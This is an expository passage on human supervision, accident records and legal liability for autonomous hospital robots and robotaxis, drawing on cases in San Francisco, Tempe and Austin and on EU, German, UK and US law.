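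Several of the companies' answers suggest ways to reduce assistants' workload. Zoox watches how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, takes robotaxis out of service, calls in more assistants or transfers work to another centre. Of the measures the companies described, taking vehicles out of service would have helped most in San Francisco, because it reduces the number of questions. At Motional, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent by 2026, after the software got better at going round them. These shares do not show how many questions remain.

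Aurora's remote assistants work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work for 7 hours and 45 minutes, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo measures its assistants' accuracy and how long they take. These goals conflict when requests surge, and a supervisor should then be free to answer slowly, even if that leaves more robots waiting. Missy Cummings, who directs a research centre at George Mason University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators need to control how robotaxi companies use remote assistance. Publishing how often robots ask questions and how long they wait for answers would be an easy first step.

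### Shared causes and unsafe stops

Staffing calculations usually assume that robots get into difficulty independently, but a power cut, a snowstorm or a faulty software update can affect all of them at once and may weaken the supervision too. The San Francisco outage knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo has four assistance centres in different places, so another can take over if one fails. This doesn't protect against losing the connection to the cars, or against cars across a whole city needing help at once.

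When help does not come, most driverless vehicles stop. Aurora says its trucks would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway, and the other companies describe similar arrangements. The harm from each stop depends on how many other vehicles have stopped and who needs to get past, so stopping is a good outcome for one truck on a hard shoulder but not for hundreds of cars in the lanes of a dark city. Smith has spent four years asking the industry to set a minimum standard for what counts as a "minimal risk condition". He says a car arguably should not be classified as needing no human fallback if it just pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not.

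The hospital has the same problem on a smaller scale. In a power cut the lifts may fail, staff push beds along the corridors, and every robot that stops because of low confidence is in their way. Designers can mark places where a robot may wait and make it keep enough charge to reach one. They should also fit a brake release that any nurse can use. A nurse with a patient on a trolley shouldn't have to go through the steps that firefighters in San Francisco follow to move a driverless car. The firefighters first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car, then wait for a remote assistant to move it, and can take control and move it themselves only if that fails.

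San Francisco has asked the state to require emergency plans that expand as each fleet grows, and to make companies test them with the city in tabletop exercises and on the road. The city had a warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo's hotline and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) explains that since July 2026, state law has required companies to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds. After another breakdown on 4 July, the mayor wrote a letter that month about Waymo's traffic disruptions, KQED reports.

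A hospital can run a useful drill in an afternoon. If 20 robots each ask a question every two hours and each answer takes two minutes, answering them takes a third of one person's time. If the automatic doors lose power and each robot asks every five minutes, the work takes eight people. The hospital could simulate that surge on a quiet Sunday with the wireless network disconnected in one wing, then measure the longest wait for an answer and count the passages too narrow for a bed.

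The hospital should test separately whether its assistants notice wrong scores. Suppose it hides 50 recorded encounters with known errors among a month's ordinary questions, and the assistants catch 45. The measured catch rate is 90 per cent, and the true rate is probably between 78 and 97 per cent. Assistants who know they are being tested will do better than usual, so the hospital should spread the test out and not announce the dates.

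### Who absorbs the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, names a danger in arrangements like these. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it.

Gaube and colleagues warn that poor oversight can give people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm. The assistant in the Austin case could easily end up in that position. The assistant gave the wrong answer, but other people wrote the question, allowed a one-word reply to settle it, and decided that nobody needed to check. Waymo says it immediately decertifies assistants who make mistakes and retrains them before they return. That is reasonable, but it does nothing about the design of the question.

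Ben Green took the criticism further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the supervision the policies expect, and that the promise of supervision makes officials and the public more willing to accept faulty algorithms. Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm suits the task and that tests support the proposed form of supervision.

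The experiments largely support Green's pessimism about people who only watch a reliable machine. They are weaker evidence against supervisors who have a clear picture, enough time and specific questions to answer about a stationary robot. Someone also has to talk to an injured person, call an ambulance and answer a firefighter's call, as the assistant in Santa Monica and the dispatchers in San Francisco knew. A supervisor who catches only a few errors may still be worth paying if those errors would otherwise break someone's hip.

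The hospital can act on both arguments by keeping its supervisors but counting only the protection they have been shown to provide. Suppose an unsupervised robot would injure one person in 100,000 passes, and the hospital approves it because a supervisor is expected to prevent nine injuries in ten. The expected rate is then one injury in a million passes. If tests show that the supervisor would prevent only four in ten, the rate is about one in 167,000, six times what the hospital accepted. A hospital that has never run the test should assume the supervisor would prevent none, and should not approve a robot that is too dangerous on that assumption.

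## Legal responsibility and correction after harm

Even if a hospital relies only on protection that its supervisors have been shown to provide, a patient may still fall in a corridor and break a hip. Someone then has to find the fault and correct it in every robot that has it, and someone has to compensate the patient. Several laws apply to these tasks, though none sets the weights in a robot's scoring. Many of the duties they impose begin between December 2026 and August 2028.

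| Law | Who has the main duties | Position in early December 2026 | Closest it comes to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Maker | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Bars changes to settings that could create a hazard |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 14 | Maker | Postponed to 2 August 2028 for AI in products; no longer binds machinery directly | People must be able to override the system |
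| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Maker | Covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 | A dangerous weight can make a product defective |
| German Road Traffic Act | Maker, keeper and technical supervisor | Driverless rules in force since July 2021 | Puts human life first |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Company behind the driving system, and the operator | Main scheme planned for the second half of 2027 | Sets a standard for overall safety |
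| US federal performance standards | Vehicle maker | In preparation | Nothing yet |

### Robots in the European Union

In EU law the hospital robot is a machine, so its maker will have to follow the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). The regulation replaces a 2006 directive and, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document, will also apply in Northern Ireland. Dealers may still sell robots that were already on the market before 20 January 2027, so a hospital buying one next year should ask which rules the robot meets.

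The maker has to eliminate hazards where possible and otherwise minimise them. Only then may it turn to protective devices, and finally to warnings. This ranks the remedies by priority but includes no acceptable injury rate and no rule for trading safety against speed.

The regulation requires the maker to set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment and to design the robot so that operators cannot change settings in ways that could create a hazard. The robot must also collect evidence of any change to its software or configuration. If the maker has approved safety weights between 0.7 and 0.8, the robot should record a ward manager's change to 0.75 and prevent a change to 0.5.

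A remote supervisor may start a mobile robot, stop it or move it to a safe position, but only while able to see its movements, directly or on a screen. A nurse could therefore release a waiting robot but apparently could not choose its path past a patient. The robot must also not operate when the supervisory function is inactive. Read literally, this requires a robot that loses its wireless connection to stop where it is, even in the path of a bed, although another clause requires that a lost connection create no hazard. Makers will have to reconcile the two requirements, perhaps by treating the last few metres to a waiting bay as part of stopping.

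The AI Act would have added further duties. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, override them and stop them. Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically. Both articles were due to cover AI in products from August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed that date by a year and stopped these articles from applying directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP, a French body that studies occupational risks, makers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

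The European Trade Union Confederation objects in Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that this leaves workers without AI-specific protection until 2028. Its objection to the timing is weaker than it looks, because the rules for AI in other products start to apply on the same day. Its complaint that nobody knows what the new requirements will contain is stronger. Until standards exist, makers still have to assess risks, and Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to take account of the latest science and technology to limit their liability.

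Some scoring robots may fall entirely outside the new requirements. The AI Act covers systems that infer how to produce their output, so a weighted sum may not count as AI if engineers wrote its functions and weights by hand, though a learned pedestrian detector probably would. The Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment of machine-learning safety systems with "self-evolving behaviour", but it does not define the term, so it is unclear whether the requirement applies to a network that stops learning before it leaves the factory.

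### Driverless vehicles

Germany's Road Traffic Act bans weighing lives by personal characteristics. It also gives a remote "technical supervisor" more authority than the Machinery Regulation does. The supervisor can deactivate the vehicle or approve a manoeuvre the vehicle proposes. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must first bring itself to a safe state, then propose ways to continue and send the supervisor the data needed to judge them. It must not carry out a manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger anyone.

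The UK act requires the government to write safety principles that make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That is a higher standard than the one in the Waymo comparison, which included drunk and distracted drivers. The act also provides for inspectors who investigate accidents to learn from them rather than to assign blame.

The United States has no federal standard for how well a driverless vehicle must drive. In June 2026, NHTSA withdrew its proposal for a voluntary programme of evaluation and public reporting (Mondaq, *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). In July, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the government was working on requirements for how these vehicles behave on the road. At the end of July, NHTSA announced a three-year,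 $5 million consortium to gather data for the first performance standards (Hunton, *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework*, 2026). NHTSA is also preparing guidance on remote assistance and on what should happen after a crash (Mondaq, *Green Lights And Red Flags*, 2026).

The brake proposal shows how a safety standard can fail to test the software's decision to brake. For driverless vehicles, NHTSA would measure stopping distance from the moment the software sends the braking command, so the second for which Uber's software suppressed braking in Tempe would not count.

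A legal minimum weight would not solve this. A maker could comply with it and still make safety count for less by stretching the safety scale. Legislators would also have to set the criteria and scales for every kind of robot. The Streetsblog opinion piece argues that regulators need evidence of how a vehicle behaves in exceptional situations, not every line of its software. This is sensible for approval tests, but rare injuries take years to show up in behaviour. An inspector who could read the trade-off in ordinary units, such as hours of delay per bruise, might find an unacceptable trade-off before it hurt anybody.

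### What the record has to hold

The trade unionists' article in Social Europe describes a hypothetical forklift whose automatic brake fails to react to a worker. The driver stops in time, but there is no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. A robot that uses weighted scoring needs a fuller record than most machines because more parts of its decision can be wrong.

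| Entry | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Sensor data and the objects detected | Whether the robot registered the person |
| All the candidate actions | Whether a safer action was on the list |
| Actions the safety filter rejected, with reasons | Whether a hard limit removed the best option |
| Predictions, marks and the range of each scale | Whether a prediction or a scale was wrong |
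| Weights, limits and thresholds | Which trade-off the robot applied |
| Versions of the software, map and settings | What had changed, when, and on whose authority |
| Questions to people, the pictures sent, answers and times | What the supervisor knew and how long they had |
| Commands and measured movement | Whether the wheels and brakes did as commanded |

The law requires only limited records of a robot's decisions. The European Union will require machines to keep a log of interventions and safety software versions for five years. It will require data on safety decisions only for self-evolving systems, and only for a year. Both records are officially meant to show compliance to an authority that asks, so an injured patient has no direct right to see them. German law requires a driverless vehicle's keeper (the person or company that runs it) to store its position, speed, software status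 and released manoeuvres, among other things, but not the scores or weights behind each choice.

The Machinery Regulation requires records to be kept for only a year, but the revised Product Liability Directive gives injured people three years to sue, counted from when they know of the harm, the defect and who is responsible. A hospital should therefore keep every accident record for much longer than a year.

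The marks take a manageable amount of storage. A planner that compares 14,760 candidates on three criteria four times a second would produce about 2.5 gigabytes of marks an hour, at four bytes per mark. Keeping only the marks for the ten best candidates in each comparison would reduce this to less than 2 megabytes an hour. The robot should also keep the marks for stopping, even when stopping ranks last, because investigators will always ask why it did not stop.

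The robot can overwrite most of its recorded data after a few days, provided something preserves the record of an accident. A collision sensor is not enough, since a robot that mistakes a patient for a trolley may not register that it has hurt anyone. Any nurse should therefore be able to save the last ten minutes of data by pressing a button. The hospital should also keep its own copy in case the manufacturer's account is incomplete. In 2024, the robotaxi company Cruise admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators that omitted that its car had dragged a woman in San Francisco.

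### One accident, four possible causes

Suppose a nurse hears a crash and finds a patient, who uses a walking frame, on the floor beside the robot. The patient has a broken hip, and nobody saw how fast the robot was moving. Four logs would fit what the nurse found. Their totals are listed in the order full speed, slow and stop.

| Cause | Object detected | Safety weight | Totals | Human input | Action |
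|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong mark | Laundry trolley | 0.7 | 1.00, 0.88, 0.73 | None | Full speed |
| Wrong weight | Patient | 0.6 | 0.82, 0.78, 0.64 | None | Full speed |
| Missing criterion | Patient | 0.7 | 0.79, 0.81, 0.73 | None | Slow |
| Supervisor's error | Uncertain, so the robot stopped and asked | 0.7 | 1.00, 0.88, 0.73 after the answer | "Trolley" | Full speed |

If the software mistook the patient for a trolley, engineers have to improve the detector. Raising the safety weight would not change the robot's choice, because all three actions have the same safety score.

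If the detection and marks were right but someone had lowered the weight to 0.6, the change log should identify who did it. The hospital can restore the approved value and find out why the robot accepted the change. If 0.6 was the approved value, the people who set the weights have to decide whether they still accept that trade-off now that they have seen a result.

In the third case the robot did what its designers intended. The video shows its wheel catching a drip line, a hazard that the marks don't include. Raising the safety weight above 0.83 would have made the robot stop, but it would also make the robot stop for every similar patient without a drip line. The robot could still run over a line in a corridor where passing seemed almost free of risk. The designer instead needs to add the hazard to the predicted harm and fit a sensor that can detect a thin tube.

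When a supervisor gives a wrong answer, the hospital should find out why before retraining them. If the picture clearly showed a man with a walking frame, the hospital might ask for a second opinion on such questions. If it showed a grey shape against a bright window, the hospital should check the camera. If the supervising nurse had eleven other questions waiting, the hospital needs more staff or fewer robots.

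Investigators can test each explanation by running the same software on the recorded inputs and correcting one entry at a time. This can mislead them when two faults coincide. Suppose the robot mistook the patient for a trolley and also had a safety weight of 0.6. If they correct only the weight, full speed still scores 1.00 and wins. If they correct only the detection, full speed still wins by 0.82 to 0.78. Each fault appears harmless when tested alone, but the robot slows down when investigators correct both.

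### Changing the weights after deployment

After an accident, a hospital may want to raise the safety weight the same evening. With a safety weight of 0.85, the robot would stop for the patient in the original corridor, because stopping scores 0.865 and passing slowly scores 0.855. Each stop makes the delivery about 54 seconds late. If the robot meets 40 such patients a day, it will spend about 36 minutes a day standing in corridors that beds and resuscitation teams also use.

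Raising a criterion's weight can also increase harm that the criterion doesn't measure. Suppose a robot scores its options on collision risk, calmness and punctuality, with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and higher scores are better. A gentle pass scores 0.90 on both collision risk and calmness, while a sharp swerve scores 0.95 on collision risk and 0.70 on calmness. If their punctuality scores are equal, the gentle pass leads by 0.01. If the designer raises the collision weight to 0.8 and halves the other two, the swerve leads by 0.02. The robot will then hit slightly fewer people but startle more of them, and a startled patient can be hurt in a fall.

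Permission to change a weight should therefore depend on whether the new value has been tested. The hospital may choose a value within the range the maker has tested, if whoever is responsible for patient safety agrees. Only the maker should be able to go outside that range, after repeating its risk assessment. In an emergency, any nurse should be able to stop the robot, and a manager should be able to withdraw it from a ward, since either action is safer than running the robot with an untested weight.

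The Machinery Regulation has a gap in its rule on modified machines. Someone who makes a "substantial modification" takes on the maker's duties. But a change that the maker did not plan and that increases a risk counts as substantial only if it also requires new guards or protective devices that affect the safety controls, or extra measures for stability or strength. If a hospital found a way to lower the safety weight to 0.6, its robot would be more dangerous, but the change might not count as substantial.

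Before releasing a new weight, the maker should rerun every recorded encounter with it, including the accident, and have someone examine each choice that changes. It should then update a few robots before the rest. Suppose a maker has 1,000 robots, each making 300 passes a day, and an update raises the injury rate to one in 100,000 passes. If every robot gets the update at once, about 42 people will be hurt in two weeks. If only 20 robots get it, the expected number is 0.84. Such a trial has a 43 per cent chance of ending with nobody hurt, so the maker should watch near misses, which are frequent enough to reveal the problem. Every robot should keep the previous version so that the maker can restore it within minutes.

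A regulator can grant permission in stages in a similar way. NHTSA has allowed the robotaxi company Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, although the vehicles do not meet some federal standards. Hunton notes that the exemption lets the agency issue operating authorisations that may expand as the software matures.

Authorities can also act against a robot that meets every requirement. If an EU country finds that a compliant machine still endangers people, the country must require the company to remove the risk, withdraw the product or recall it. For software, a recall often means an update, as it did for Cruise's 950 vehicles. Waymo's experience with school buses suggests that a regulator should close such a case only when the dangerous behaviour has stopped, however many vehicles have received the fix.

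### Who should answer for the harm

The case for holding the maker liable is that it can make the robot safer. Suppose a better detector would cost the maker €300,000 a year and prevent five injuries a year across 50 hospitals, each injury costing €100,000. The detector is worth buying because it would save €500,000 a year in injury costs. No hospital would pay for it alone, since one hospital's share of the saving is only €10,000, but a maker that had to pay for all the injuries would buy it.

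The revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and requires the maker to pay for injuries caused by a defect, even if the maker was not careless. The maker is also liable for defects that its updates introduce and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company withholds it. A maker without a usable log could find it hard to defend itself.

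A robot's maker can argue that it does not control how a hospital uses the robot. The hospital chooses which corridors the robot uses, decides how many people answer its questions, and benefits when blood arrives sooner. If the hospital sends a robot tested with adults onto a children's ward, the maker may have had no way to prevent a resulting accident. German road law makes a vehicle's keeper, who is in a similar position to the hospital, liable without proof of fault. In Britain, the insurer of a self-driving vehicle pays the injured person first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

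Paying compensation before settling who was at fault also suits a hospital. A patient with a broken hip should not have to prove whether a detector, a weight or a nurse was at fault before receiving any money. The hospital or its insurer could pay the patient, then use the log to recover the money from the maker if the design was at fault. This works only if the purchase contract gives the hospital access to the log.

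Supervisors have the weakest position in this dispute because they are the easiest to identify. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator behind the wheel pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Her phone had distracted her, but Uber had made the decisions about the car's emergency braking.

The trade union confederation wants responsibility to stay with those who design, make and deploy the technology. Exempting supervisors completely would go too far, since a nurse who approves every request without looking can cause an injury that a careful colleague would have prevented. It would be fairer to blame a supervisor only when the log shows they had clear information, enough time and the power to act, and to make their employer pay compensation even then.
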